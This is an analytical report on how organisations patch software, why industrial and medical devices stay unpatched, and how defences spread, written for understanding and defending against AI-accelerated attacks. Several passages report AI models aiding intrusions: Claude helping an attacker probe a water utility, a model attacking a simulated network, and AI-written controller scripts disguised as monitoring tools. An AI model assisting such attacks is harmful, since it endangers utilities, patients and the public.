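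*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how a gap in the software inventory led to a breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax. On 6 March 2017 the Apache project announced a flaw in Struts, a tool for building web applications. The US government alerted Equifax, which spread the warning internally and finished patching within days, but missed one old web application because it relied on employees to know what software each application used. Attackers got in on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax shut the application down at the end of July. Years earlier, an audit had recommended an accurate inventory and automatic patching tools.

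After finding the affected machines, the bank ranks the patch against the others waiting to be installed. Software can check whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and whether a machine can be reached from the internet. It can't identify an ordinary-looking server as the one that handles every salary payment unless somebody has recorded this.

The bank's engineers then test the patch. The software maker has already tested it, but not with the bank's own payment system, so the engineers install it on a copy of that system and check that payments still go through. A computer can run such tests in minutes once somebody has written them, but old systems often have none.

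The bank also needs to approve the installation through a process called change management. Managers review planned changes to live systems to prevent two teams from altering connected systems on the same night, and to ensure that someone can undo a change that fails. A company can approve routine updates in advance, but it usually wants a person to take responsibility for a change to its payment system.

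Many patches take effect only after a restart, so the bank waits for a maintenance window, a period when it has agreed that the system may be unavailable. Automation alone does not shorten this wait. The bank could avoid it by running several copies of the system and restarting them one at a time, but it might have to redesign an older system first.

When the window arrives, the bank patches a few machines and watches them before moving on to larger groups, which limits the damage if a patch is faulty. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Software can manage a staged rollout and stop it when machines begin to fail. Finally, the bank scans its machines again, because an installation can fail unnoticed and some laptops will have been switched off.

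Invented but plausible times show where automation would help. They assume a maintenance window every two weeks, so the average wait is seven days.

| Step | Days now | Days with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 2 | 0 |
| Ranking | 1 | 0 |
| Testing | 6 | 2 |
| Approval | 4 | 1 |
| Wait for a maintenance window | 7 | 7 |
| Staged rollout | 7 | 4 |
| Checking | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 14 |

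Automation halves the total installation time, and half of the remaining time is spent waiting for the maintenance window. In an emergency, the bank can open an extra window. It can also protect itself before patching by switching off the affected feature or blocking the attack at its firewall. Such measures are the only protection for equipment that cannot accept patches.

### Remediation before the 2026 models

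Organisations were already falling behind on fixes before AI models began finding flaws in bulk. Verizon's annual study of data breaches covers about 13,000 organisations in its 2026 edition. They had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

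Verizon's data cover November 2024 to October 2025, ending about five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so the 2026 models cannot have caused the decline. Verizon attributed the decline to the growing number of flaws, and the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's finding that the median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical flaws. The figures describe organisations as they entered the patch wave, and the next edition of Verizon's report should be the first to show how they coped with it.

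The 43-day figure probably understates how long patching took because it covers only flaws that were fully fixed, as does Anthropic's two-week average for serious flaws.

The 26% figure, on the other hand, can make organisations look less protected than they were. Verizon appears to count a flaw as fully remediated only when an organisation has fixed every affected machine. Suppose a company has 100 affected machines, and each has an independent 99% chance of getting the patch in time. The chance that all of them get it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. When the company falls short, it will usually have missed only one or two machines. Even one unpatched system can be enough for a breach, though, as it was at Equifax, where attackers got in through a single application.

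Fixes that need no patch can take even longer. At companies' outside suppliers, weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took a median of nearly eight months to correct.

### Reading a survival curve

A survival curve avoids some of the problems with averages because it includes flaws that nobody has fixed. It counts each flaw on each machine separately and shows what share is still open after each week. The curve is steep while owners are patching quickly and flattens when they have almost stopped.

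The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations, all about flaws on CISA's list. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives the share of instances still unfixed at different times after CISA listed the flaw. Each year in the table runs from the previous November to October.

| Time since listing | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
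|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 days | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 days | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 days | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 days | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Total instances (millions) | 68.7 | 120.8 | 295.8 | 527.3 |

In 2025, 35% of instances were still open after 28 days, 20.6% after 91 days and 9.0% after a year. If every instance had the same chance of being patched each day, only 0.35^(91/28), or about 3%, would have been open after 91 days, and roughly one in a million after a year. Evidently, the instances that remain after the first month are much harder to patch than the rest, or nobody is trying to patch them.

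Between days 280 and 364, the share of instances still unfixed fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%. Qualys concluded that the remaining 9%, about 47 million instances, had no prospect of a near-term fix under current practices. Its explanations include old system designs, restricted maintenance windows and machines that nobody clearly owns.

Part of this tail may come from how Qualys counted. It reports 47.3 million instances open at day 364 and 47.1 million open when its observations ended, so almost all of the tail was still open at the end. Some of these instances involved flaws that CISA had listed only months earlier, so nobody could yet know whether they would stay open for a year. Qualys acknowledges the shorter follow-up for these newer flaws but believes it makes the tail look slightly better than it is. The totals suggest it could also make the tail look worse.

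The total number of instances grew 7.7-fold in four years. The number of organisations in Qualys's data grew only modestly, so most of the increase came from more instances per organisation.

### Is there a limit on human-run patching?

Verizon suggested that the data might be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for remediation. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Qualys's head of threat research, Abbasi, treats this as a limit on any process that depends on human triage, approvals and maintenance windows, and argues that only automated remediation, which Qualys sells, can overcome it.

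In all four years, between 58% and 63% of instances of flaws were still open a week after an organisation detected them, despite new tools and stronger pressure from regulators. This is the best evidence for a limit on how fast organisations can install fixes.

But maintenance schedules could produce the same pattern. If a company patches once a month and flaws turn up at random times, only about 23% of them (7/30) will be found within a week of the next maintenance window. The other 77% will still be open after a week, no matter how many engineers the company has. It could patch faster by scheduling more windows, without automating any of the work.

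The growing workload also doesn't explain the whole curve. The number of instances rose by 145% between 2023 and 2024, yet organizations did better at every point on the curve. It rose by another 78% in 2025, and they did worse. But the number of instances they closed also rose that year, from 285 million to 480 million, when it should have levelled off if people had reached the limit of what they could handle. These counts are also a poor measure of human effort, because one engineer can send the same patch to 10,000 laptops.

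Qualys also reports that the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days in 2025, while the mean fell from 32.0 to 23.6 days. Both figures leave out instances that are still open, of which 2025 had 47 million. The 2025 mean will rise as organisations close the slow ones, so the fall does not prove that organisations became faster.

The totals mix automatic and manual patching. A better test would compare organisations that patch automatically with those that patch manually, measuring how quickly they fix the same flaws on similar machines. Until someone publishes such a test, the data show only that organisations rarely patch most of their machines in the first week, not that they can't.

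That first week matters more now that an AI model can turn a patch into an exploit within hours. Qualys studied 52 exploited flaws with well-documented histories and found that for 88% of them, the average organisation took longer to patch the flaw than attackers took to begin exploiting it. This measure is harsh on defenders because it compares the time of the first attack anywhere in the world with the average organisation's patching time. Attackers had also exploited half of the 52 flaws before they were disclosed, so faster patching could not have prevented those first attacks, though it would still have protected later victims. Organisations took an average of 263 days to patch one flaw in Cisco's networking software that attackers had begun exploiting a month before its disclosure.

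### CISA's three-day deadline

On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered US civilian agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive, sets each deadline by four questions:

- Can people reach the vulnerable machine from the public internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
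- Does the exploit give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE, but each agency has to work out which of its own machines are exposed. The answers can combine in 16 ways. *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, sorts these combinations into five groups.

| Deadline | Which flaws it covers |
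|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | Listed flaws that give total control |
| 3 days | Some unlisted flaws, such as one that gives total control of an exposed machine through an automated attack |
| 14 days | Most other listed flaws and several dangerous unlisted combinations |
| 60 days | Lower-risk flaws, such as one that gives partial control of an internal machine through an automated attack |
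| Next system upgrade | Flaws that meet none of the four criteria |

The previous directive gave agencies 14 days to fix most listed flaws and six months for older ones, regardless of which machine they affected. The new directive sets shorter deadlines for a few flaws and longer ones for many. When CISA analysed one large agency, only 1% of its vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. This should free staff to work on the urgent flaws, although at that rate an agency with a million open instances would still have 10,000 to fix within three days.

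Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also objected that CISA's guidance does not address flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are exploiting but CISA has not yet listed. Even with full automation, the invented bank could meet a three-day deadline only if it opened an emergency window and shortened its staged rollout.

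Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines, so there are no compliance results yet. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's security programme for cloud services, set the same date for providers to adopt matching rules. CISA may find it hard to enforce the deadlines. Its previous directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that were late, as SecurityWeek noted.

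Agencies faced an early example of such a deadline in October, when attackers were exploiting flaws in the programming language PHP that could give them control of a web server without a password. *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 October that CISA had told agencies to fix the flaws by 29 October.

### The cost of haste

Three weeks later, the classified communications network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, had failed. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and other sources attributed the failure to the patching of PHP flaws. By 20 November the network appeared to be working again. CISA's directive does not cover national security systems, so its deadlines were probably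 not the reason for the NSA's haste.

The NSA's outage was one of several that month. Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration also had failures, and a communications breakdown at the FAA grounded aircraft for hours. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the causes appeared to be a mixture of routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions.

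Senator Mark Warner blamed the pressure to patch large numbers of AI-discovered flaws at once, in systems never built for that pace. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a congressional official as saying that organisations were pushing through more patches "than the system was designed for", and reports that bank executives had given Congress a similar explanation.

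The evidence that security patches were responsible is strongest for the NSA, where a named official identified the software involved. For the banks, it comes from accounts of private briefings, and for some of the other outages there is little evidence. At a hearing on 18 November, Clayton said the incidents were unrelated. He and other officials had no evidence that cyberattacks had caused them, and saw no sign that attackers were exploiting the time patching takes (Starks, 2026, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*).

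More patches would cause more outages even if nobody rushed. If a company installs 100 patches a month and one in 1,000 causes an outage, it will have 1.2 outages a year on average. At 300 patches a month, it will have 3.6. If it also cuts its testing and the failure rate doubles, it will have 7.2. A rise in outages is therefore weak evidence that organisations have become careless, but it gives managers a reason to restore slower checks.

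Testing fixes for longer also leaves systems exposed to attack for longer. Representative Jim Himes accepted that faster patching could cause more frequent outages but called the recent pace vital for security. An organisation can reduce both risks by rushing fixes only for the few flaws that attackers are likely to use, as CISA's directive intends, and by improving its ability to undo a bad update quickly.

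### Organisations with little security staff

Many companies don't have enough people to make this choice well. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. According to a UK government survey that their paper cites, only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The other 68% don't necessarily patch late, since some may leave automatic updates switched on.

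A small company may have one technician, who also sets up new laptops and repairs the printers. That person has no test copy of the accounting system and nobody to call if an update breaks it after hours. Waiting to install the update is then reasonable, because the company would notice an outage at once, while an unpatched flaw may never cause visible harm.

Money alone doesn't ensure that an organization installs fixes quickly. Equifax had a security executive, regular audits and a staffed IT department, but its security and operations teams reported to different executives and communicated badly, and it had not acted on an audit's recommendations.

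Neglecting security used to be fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce. Suppose an attack on a small company takes $5,000 worth of an expert's time and has a 5% chance of bringing in a $20,000 ransom. The expected income is $1,000, so a profit-seeking criminal would choose another target. If AI reduces the cost to $200, the attack becomes worthwhile, although the company's defences have not changed. Murphy and Stone expect many more attacks on such companies as a result, and they expect most of the companies to invest in security only after serious damage. The increase may be smaller than they predict if criminal gangs still need people to negotiate ransoms and launder the money.

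A small company that relies on phones, browsers and cloud services also has an advantage over the bank, because it gets most of its patches automatically, without a committee having to approve them. Its longest exposure is likely to be in any systems it runs itself, such as an old server with custom software whose author left years ago.

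## Industrial and embedded devices that cannot be patched

Many of the computers that control pumps, hospital scanners, internet connections and other equipment will never receive another update, however well their owners organise patching. Attackers can exploit a flaw in such a device for as long as it stays in use, which may be decades.

### Why these devices go unpatched

An embedded computer does one job inside a larger machine. The one in an infusion pump controls how fast a drug flows into a patient's vein. A router is a small computer that passes traffic between a local network and the internet. Factories and utilities use programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and switch equipment on and off. A PLC at a water tower might start a pump when the water falls below four metres and stop it at six. Engineers set those levels from a laptop, often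 over a network. An attacker who can write to the controller's memory can raise the stop level from six metres to sixty, and the tower will overflow.

Some devices have no practical way to receive an update. If a technician has to visit each one with a cable and spend two hours there, a utility with 400 pumping stations needs 800 hours of work to install a single patch. Others no longer get updates because the manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting the product. CISA, FBI and NCSC's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) calls a device unsupported when its manufacturer no longer patches it or monitors it for defects.

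Safety certification is another obstacle. *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes how many medical and industrial systems are certified to run only a defined set of software. In the US, the manufacturer of a medical device has to test a patch on the device, and a hospital that updates a scanner without the manufacturer's approval risks harming patients. The regulator is rarely the main difficulty, because the Food and Drug Administration does not usually need to review a change that only improves security.

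In plants that run continuously, the problem is finding time to install a patch. An oil refinery may shut down for major maintenance only once every few years, so its controllers can stay vulnerable long after a patch is released. A backup controller would let the refinery patch sooner, but it would not help the owner of a device whose maker no longer exists.

Sometimes there is nothing to patch, because the device is working as designed. Modbus, an industrial communication standard from 1979, has no passwords. A controller that uses it carries out any correctly formatted command, whoever sent it.

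Owners also leave many patchable devices unpatched. The *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2023* examined industrial devices on Microsoft customers' networks. About 46% had known flaws that could no longer be patched because their software was out of support, and another 32% had flaws that their owners could have patched. These customers used a Microsoft product to monitor their industrial networks, so they probably took more care than most owners.

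### How long devices stay in use

A device's design life is how long its maker expects the hardware to work. The maker may stop issuing patches well before that period ends, and the owner may keep using the device well after it. Suppose a hospital bought a scanner in 2012 that runs on Windows 7 and has a design life of 15 years. Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 7 in January 2020, so the scanner would go without regular patches for seven years even if the hospital replaced it on time in 2027.

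Published figures for how long these devices stay in service are rough and measure different things. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, gives typical lifetimes. In a 2022 notice to hospitals, the FBI described how long medical hardware stays in use, and in May 2025 it warned about old routers. COCIR, a European trade association for makers of medical imaging equipment, publishes a replacement target, but its members profit when hospitals replace scanners sooner.

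| Equipment | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Office computers | 3–5 years | Typical lifetime (NIST) |
| Industrial control systems | 10–15 years, sometimes longer | Typical lifetime (NIST) |
| Medical devices | 10–30 years | Time the hardware stays in use (FBI) |
| Hospital imaging equipment | At most 10% older than 10 years | Recommended age mix (COCIR) |
| Home and small-office routers | About 15 years | Age of some models that criminals were still exploiting in 2025 (FBI) |

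A recently bought device can also have an old design. Siemens introduced its S7-300 controllers in the mid-1990s and began phasing them out only in 2023. A factory that bought one in 2022 has a controller designed before most companies connected their machines to the internet.

Inventories would give better figures for devices' actual ages, but many owners don't have one. US civilian agencies were supposed to finish listing their networked devices by September 2024. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026), a report by the US government's auditors, found that two years later only 15 of 22 agencies had an inventory. Seven had met all the requirements, which included keeping the inventory up to date and recording each device's software version.

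### The arithmetic of replacement

Suppose a type of device lasts exactly 20 years, and the devices in use today are evenly spread in age from new to 20 years old. Owners then replace 5% of today's devices each year, so 85% remain in use after three years and half after ten.

Device lifetimes vary, so some devices stay in use long after the average one is replaced. If owners replaced a random 5% of devices each year, about 60% of today's devices would remain after ten years and 36% after 20. Replacement helps only if the new device is more secure. A utility that swaps a broken controller for an identical spare may keep the same flaw for another 20 years.

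The companies that signed the August 2026 open letter expected far more AI-enabled attacks within months and, as Coker reported, urged organisations to upgrade or replace legacy systems. An owner who replaced 5% of their devices a year would replace about one in 40 in the first six months.

However, the risk can fall much faster than the average age of the equipment. A utility might have 1,000 controllers, 100 of them reachable from the internet. If attackers have a 20% chance a year of taking over each exposed controller and a 1% chance for each of the others, the utility should expect to lose control of 20 + 9 = 29 controllers a year.

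If the utility replaces 50 controllers in order of age, about five of them will be exposed. Assuming attackers cannot take over the new controllers, expected losses fall by 1.45, or 5%. If it replaces 50 exposed controllers first, expected losses fall by ten, or 34%. After two years of replacing exposed controllers first, the utility has replaced only a tenth of its equipment, but expected losses have fallen by 69%, from 29 to nine.

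The utility could get nearly the same benefit without buying any controllers. If it disconnected the 100 exposed controllers from the internet and their risk fell to 1%, like the rest, it would expect to lose ten controllers a year. That number depends on how easily attackers can get in by other routes, such as the utility's office network. If AI tripled the 1% risk, the utility would expect to lose 30 a year, more than it was losing before it disconnected any.

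### When obscurity stops protecting equipment

Industrial equipment used to have some protection because few attackers understood it. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, who says there may be only 12 of a given system in the world. An attacker might have spent months learning such a system to develop a method that worked against only one plant. Wieczorek says this now takes "$3 and three minutes" with a language model. That is surely too low for a complete attack on a working plant, but even at a few thousand dollars, many more targets would be worth attacking.

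AI can also help defend those 12 systems. Security companies rarely built products for equipment with so few buyers, but Wieczorek expects AI agents to make custom protection affordable. The owner still has to test it on a working plant, where a mistake can stop production.

An attacker who wants to damage a chosen piece of equipment usually also needs some understanding of the process that the plant's controllers run. The number 6.0 in a controller's memory might be the maximum level of a water tower or the speed of a fan. Someone who only wants to cause disruption can change it without knowing which. A language model can explain the controller's manual, but the meaning of each number may be recorded only in the plant's own files.

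An attacker who has broken into the office network may be able to reach those files. According to the industrial security company Dragos, an attacker broke into the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico in January 2026, then used Anthropic's Claude to investigate the network. Claude helped the attacker identify a gateway to industrial equipment and a platform for managing it, and research how to get into them.

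### Demonstrations and damage in 2026

In the public record for 2026, investigators found AI use in some attacks on industrial equipment, but not in those that caused the clearest damage.

| Date (2026) | Target | Reported use of AI | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Water utility in Mexico | Claude explored the network | Attacker located industrial systems |
| May | AISI's simulated Cooling Tower network | Claude Mythos Preview attacked without human help | Success in 3 of 10 runs |
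| July | Over 100 US water and wastewater systems | None | Pressure loss, flooding, boil-water notices |
| August | Siemens controllers in the United States | AI wrote attack scripts | Reconnaissance and testing, no confirmed damage |

The July attackers used simple methods. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes how they connected to Rockwell controllers over the internet, changed the controllers' network addresses and set new passwords, which locked out the operators. Some victims had flooding, and some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reported no widespread disruption to supplies as of 4 August. Officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe,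 according to Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

That month, US agencies had warned that hackers linked to Iran were exploiting industrial controllers, but investigators had not publicly blamed Iran for the water attacks. The attackers may have used AI without leaving evidence of it, but they hardly needed it because many of the controllers had no firewall between them and the internet.

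On 19 August, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers are targeting Siemens controllers. The attackers search internet-scanning services for exposed controllers and use AI to write scripts around snap7, a free software library for communicating with Siemens equipment. The scripts look like ordinary monitoring tools, but they can read and change a controller's memory, settings and program. The agencies believe the attackers are probably testing their methods and studying the plants to prepare for later disruption.

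Nobody has publicly confirmed that these scripts damaged anything, but the agencies did observe attackers writing data to controllers, which goes beyond reconnaissance. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, quotes Brian Proctor, the head of the industrial security company Frenos, as calling this "the first half of an effects operation" and reports his view that the second half takes little effort. Proctor's company sells security testing for such equipment, so he has an interest in the threat sounding serious. But the July attacks support his point about how easy the second half is, since changing a password forced some utilities to run their plants by hand.

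At first, AI is therefore more likely to increase the number of such attacks than their sophistication. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official who now works for the security company Finite State, told Alspach that most attacks on industrial equipment have not required anything new. The July attackers concentrated on two models of Rockwell controller. With AI-written scripts, the same group could attack controllers from several manufacturers without hiring a specialist in each.

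### Protecting a device without a patch

The agencies' first recommendation is to disconnect devices from the internet. The July attacks are good evidence for this, because the attackers got in through exposed controllers. But to disconnect a device, its owner has to know about every connection. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the affected controllers were attached directly to cellular modems. CISA (2026) warned that operators, suppliers or contractors may have installed such modems without documenting them, and that routine scans may miss them. Contractors also tend to set up many customers' networks the same way, so an attacker who gets into one may be able to use the same method on others.

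Complete isolation, known as an air gap, is hard to maintain. Lee describes how staff and contractors make temporary connections for convenience and then leave them in place. Even a real air gap can fail. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, could reach isolated computers on USB drives. Many small utilities also need remote access because they lack the staff to visit every site. They can route it through a protected gateway that checks who is connecting, but must then keep the gateway patched.

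Network segmentation suits industrial equipment because a controller may need to exchange data with only two or three other computers, so the owner can block connections from all others. An attacker who takes over one of the permitted computers, such as the engineer's laptop, can still reach the controller. Lee gives no measurements of how many attacks segmentation stops. In Faghani's simulation of a badly overloaded network, most systems were compromised even with measures to contain the spread of attacks.

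A firewall can also block known attacks before they reach the device. Security companies call this virtual patching. If a controller crashes when it receives a message longer than 500 characters, the firewall can block all longer messages. This may protect a device for years after its maker has stopped issuing patches. But somebody has to discover the flaw and write the rule first, and no rule can distinguish a legitimate command to open a valve from the same command sent by an intruder on the engineer's laptop. The firewall can also have flaws of its own, as the attacks on Cisco's firewalls showed. Lee works for Cisco, which has an interest in selling firewalls.

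Monitoring takes advantage of the same predictability. Controllers usually exchange the same few messages all day, so a new program written to one at 3 a.m. stands out. The agencies advise Siemens owners to look for such changes and for connections from computers that engineers don't use. The attackers' scripts imitate monitoring tools to avoid detection, but this should work less well if the owner keeps a list of approved tools and computers. Somebody must also be able to respond to an alarm in time. If an attacker can flood a pumping station in 30 minutes and the only technician lives an hour away, the alarm will not prevent the flood.

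Many controllers have a physical switch that blocks changes to their program. The FBI and EPA recommend leaving it in the "run" position except during updates. A remote attacker can't turn the switch, so this is one of the few protections that better AI does not weaken. Engineers first have to check that the controller is running the right program, because the switch would also preserve any changes an attacker had already made.

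If other defenses fail, people may be able to run the equipment by hand. ASIS's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* describes two cases in Minnesota. In Braham, workers noticed a malfunction in the well supplying the water tower, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within 90 minutes. Residents never lost water, because the tower usually holds enough for two days. In Plymouth, attackers had compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. Officials disconnected the controllers from the cellular network and ran the sites manually.

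Switching to manual operation is the best-documented substitute for patching, and the FBI and EPA found that the ability to do so affected how much harm each victim suffered. But manual operation is slow and tiring. If a worker needs half an hour to reach and check each of Plymouth's 16 sites, one round takes eight hours. Some processes are also too fast for a person, such as protecting a power line from a short circuit, which requires a response within a fraction of a second.

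Owners can combine these measures, but the combination may be weaker than it looks because the same attack may get past several of them. If three barriers each stopped 80% of attacks independently, only 0.2^3, or 0.8%, would get through. But an attacker who steals an engineer's laptop and password may pass the remote-access gateway, the segmentation and the firewall, because all three are set up to let that engineer in.

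### Rules on unsupported devices

Governments have begun to require faster replacement. On 5 February 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which covers edge devices, the routers, firewalls and similar equipment at the boundary of a network. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate* sets out its deadlines for US civilian agencies:

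- By May 2026, report every device that appears on CISA's list of unsupported models.
- By February 2027, remove the listed devices whose support has ended by then.
- By August 2027, remove all other unsupported edge devices.
- By February 2028, have a process for finding devices and removing them before their support ends.

Agencies also had to immediately update any device whose maker still offered a supported version of its software. The directive should remove some of the easiest ways into federal networks, since edge devices can be reached from the internet and give access to the systems behind them. But it exempts operational technology, so an agency can keep an unsupported controller in its heating plant. It also does not bind companies or local utilities. CISA's list could help them decide what to replace, but it is not public, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove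 These Vulnerable Edge Devices*.

After the July attacks, Tatyana Bolton of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, called for a similar directive on operational technology. Such directives bind only federal agencies, so it would not apply to a town's water plant. Former CISA director Jen Easterly proposed at least $3 billion in new grants for state and local security, some of it to replace old controls in water facilities. Small utilities usually keep old equipment because they can't afford to replace it, and grants address that problem.

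The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places obligations on manufacturers rather than owners. For products sold from 11 December 2027, manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period and tell buyers when it ends. The period must reflect how long buyers are likely to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the likely use is shorter. A controller supported for five years but used for 20 would spend 15 years without patches, so the Act's effect on industrial equipment depends on regulators insisting on much longer support periods.

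The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does little for equipment already in use. Manufacturers must report exploited flaws even in products they sold before the Act, so a company may have to tell the authorities that attackers are exploiting a controller from 2015, but it does not have to write a patch. The Act also exempts identical spare parts, so owners can keep old designs running. Medical devices fall under separate EU rules. In the United States, a law in force since 2023 requires makers of new connected medical devices to show the regulator how they will provide security patches, but it does not cover most older devices.

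If European factories replace 5% of their controllers a year, half of those in use in December 2037 will predate the Act's support requirements.

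## How long defensive technologies take to spread

A new defence can be free and effective and still take decades to spread. Encrypted web connections went from a minority of page loads to nearly all of them in about five years. Domain name signing dates from the same decade as web encryption, but after almost 30 years about 7% of domains use it. The reasons for this difference also affect how quickly AI-based defences will reach the organisations that need them.

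### The adoption curve

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. A few people adopt first, most follow during a faster middle period, and the last holdouts take a long time. A common formula for the curve is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0))),

where t is the time in years, t0 is the moment at which half have adopted, and k sets the pace. The share is 10% when e^(−k(t − t0)) equals 9, which happens ln 9 / k, or about 2.2/k years, before t0. It reaches 90% equally long after t0. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes about 4.4/k years, or 8.8 years at k = 0.5 a year.

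Two measurements are enough to estimate k, because the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by a factor of e^k each year. For example, *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (Liu, 2025) found that the share of workers using phishing-resistant sign-in, which a fake login page cannot capture, rose from 8.6% to 14.0% in a year. The ratio rose from 0.094 to 0.163, a factor of 1.73, so k is ln 1.73, or 0.55. At that pace, going from 10% to 90% would take eight years.

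Under this formula, everyone eventually adopts the technology. In practice, adoption often levels off before then, and early measurements cannot show at what level, so estimates of k are better for comparing how fast technologies spread than for forecasting adoption.

### Encrypted web traffic

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, and lets the browser check a digital certificate showing that the site is the one named in the address. Netscape released the underlying technology in 1995, but for years certificates cost money and site owners had to install and renew them by hand.

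The nonprofit service Let's Encrypt issued its first free certificate in September 2015. Software on a website's server automatically requests the certificate, proves control of the domain and renews the certificate. According to ISRG (2025), the organisation behind the service, Let's Encrypt had issued a million certificates by March 2016 and was issuing a million a day by September 2018. The website builders Squarespace and Shopify helped it reach that rate by connecting their systems to it, which covered many customers' sites at once.

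Browser makers also pushed sites to encrypt by marking unencrypted ones as "Not Secure". Google (2016) reported that by November 2016 more than half of the pages desktop users loaded in Chrome were encrypted. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts the encrypted share in Chrome at 30–45% in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020. Those ranges imply a logistic growth rate (k) of 0.6 to 1.1 per year, or four to seven years to go from 10% to 90%.

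It is hard to say how much of this was due to free certificates and how much to pressure from browsers. Aas (2025) says in *A Note from our Executive Director* that Let's Encrypt cannot claim all the credit.

The curve then flattened into what Thompson and colleagues describe as a plateau. If growth had continued at k = 0.8, a share of 97% in 2020 would have risen to more than 99.9% by 2025. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Millions of routers use the same address, 192.168.0.1, so no certificate authority can confirm who owns it. Excluding private sites raises the encrypted share for Chrome users on Linux from 84% to nearly 97%.

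The few per cent of page loads that are still unencrypted matter because an attacker needs only one to redirect a visitor. Google therefore announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask permission before opening any public site without HTTPS for the first time.

### Signed domain names

The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. In 1990 a researcher reported that attackers could plant false addresses in it. DNSSEC, first published as a standard in 1997, adds a digital signature to each answer. A signature protects a visitor only if several parties act:

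1. The company that runs the domain's DNS records signs them.
2. The registrar that sold the name passes a fingerprint of the signing key to the registry, the organisation that runs .com or another top-level domain.
3. The registry publishes the fingerprint and signs it, and the operators of the DNS root do the same for the registry's own key.
4. The visitor's internet provider, or whoever else looks up addresses for them, checks the signatures.

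*Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, found that 92% of top-level domains were signed with DNSSEC, but only 4.3% of the names under .com were. About a third of users used a service that checks signatures in 2024, and 3.2% of lookups on one large service were for signed names. APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024) multiplied these figures to estimate that only about 1% of lookups led to a signature check.

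The same article attributes the contrast with HTTPS to who pays and who benefits. A shop that installs a certificate protects its own customers, and their browsers can confirm that it works. With DNSSEC, internet providers and DNS companies bear much of the cost, and the browser usually can't tell whether anyone checked the signature, so it has to check the site's certificate anyway. Because that check usually prevents an attacker who sends visitors to a false address from impersonating the site, DNSSEC adds little protection. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple had not signed their most heavily used domain names.

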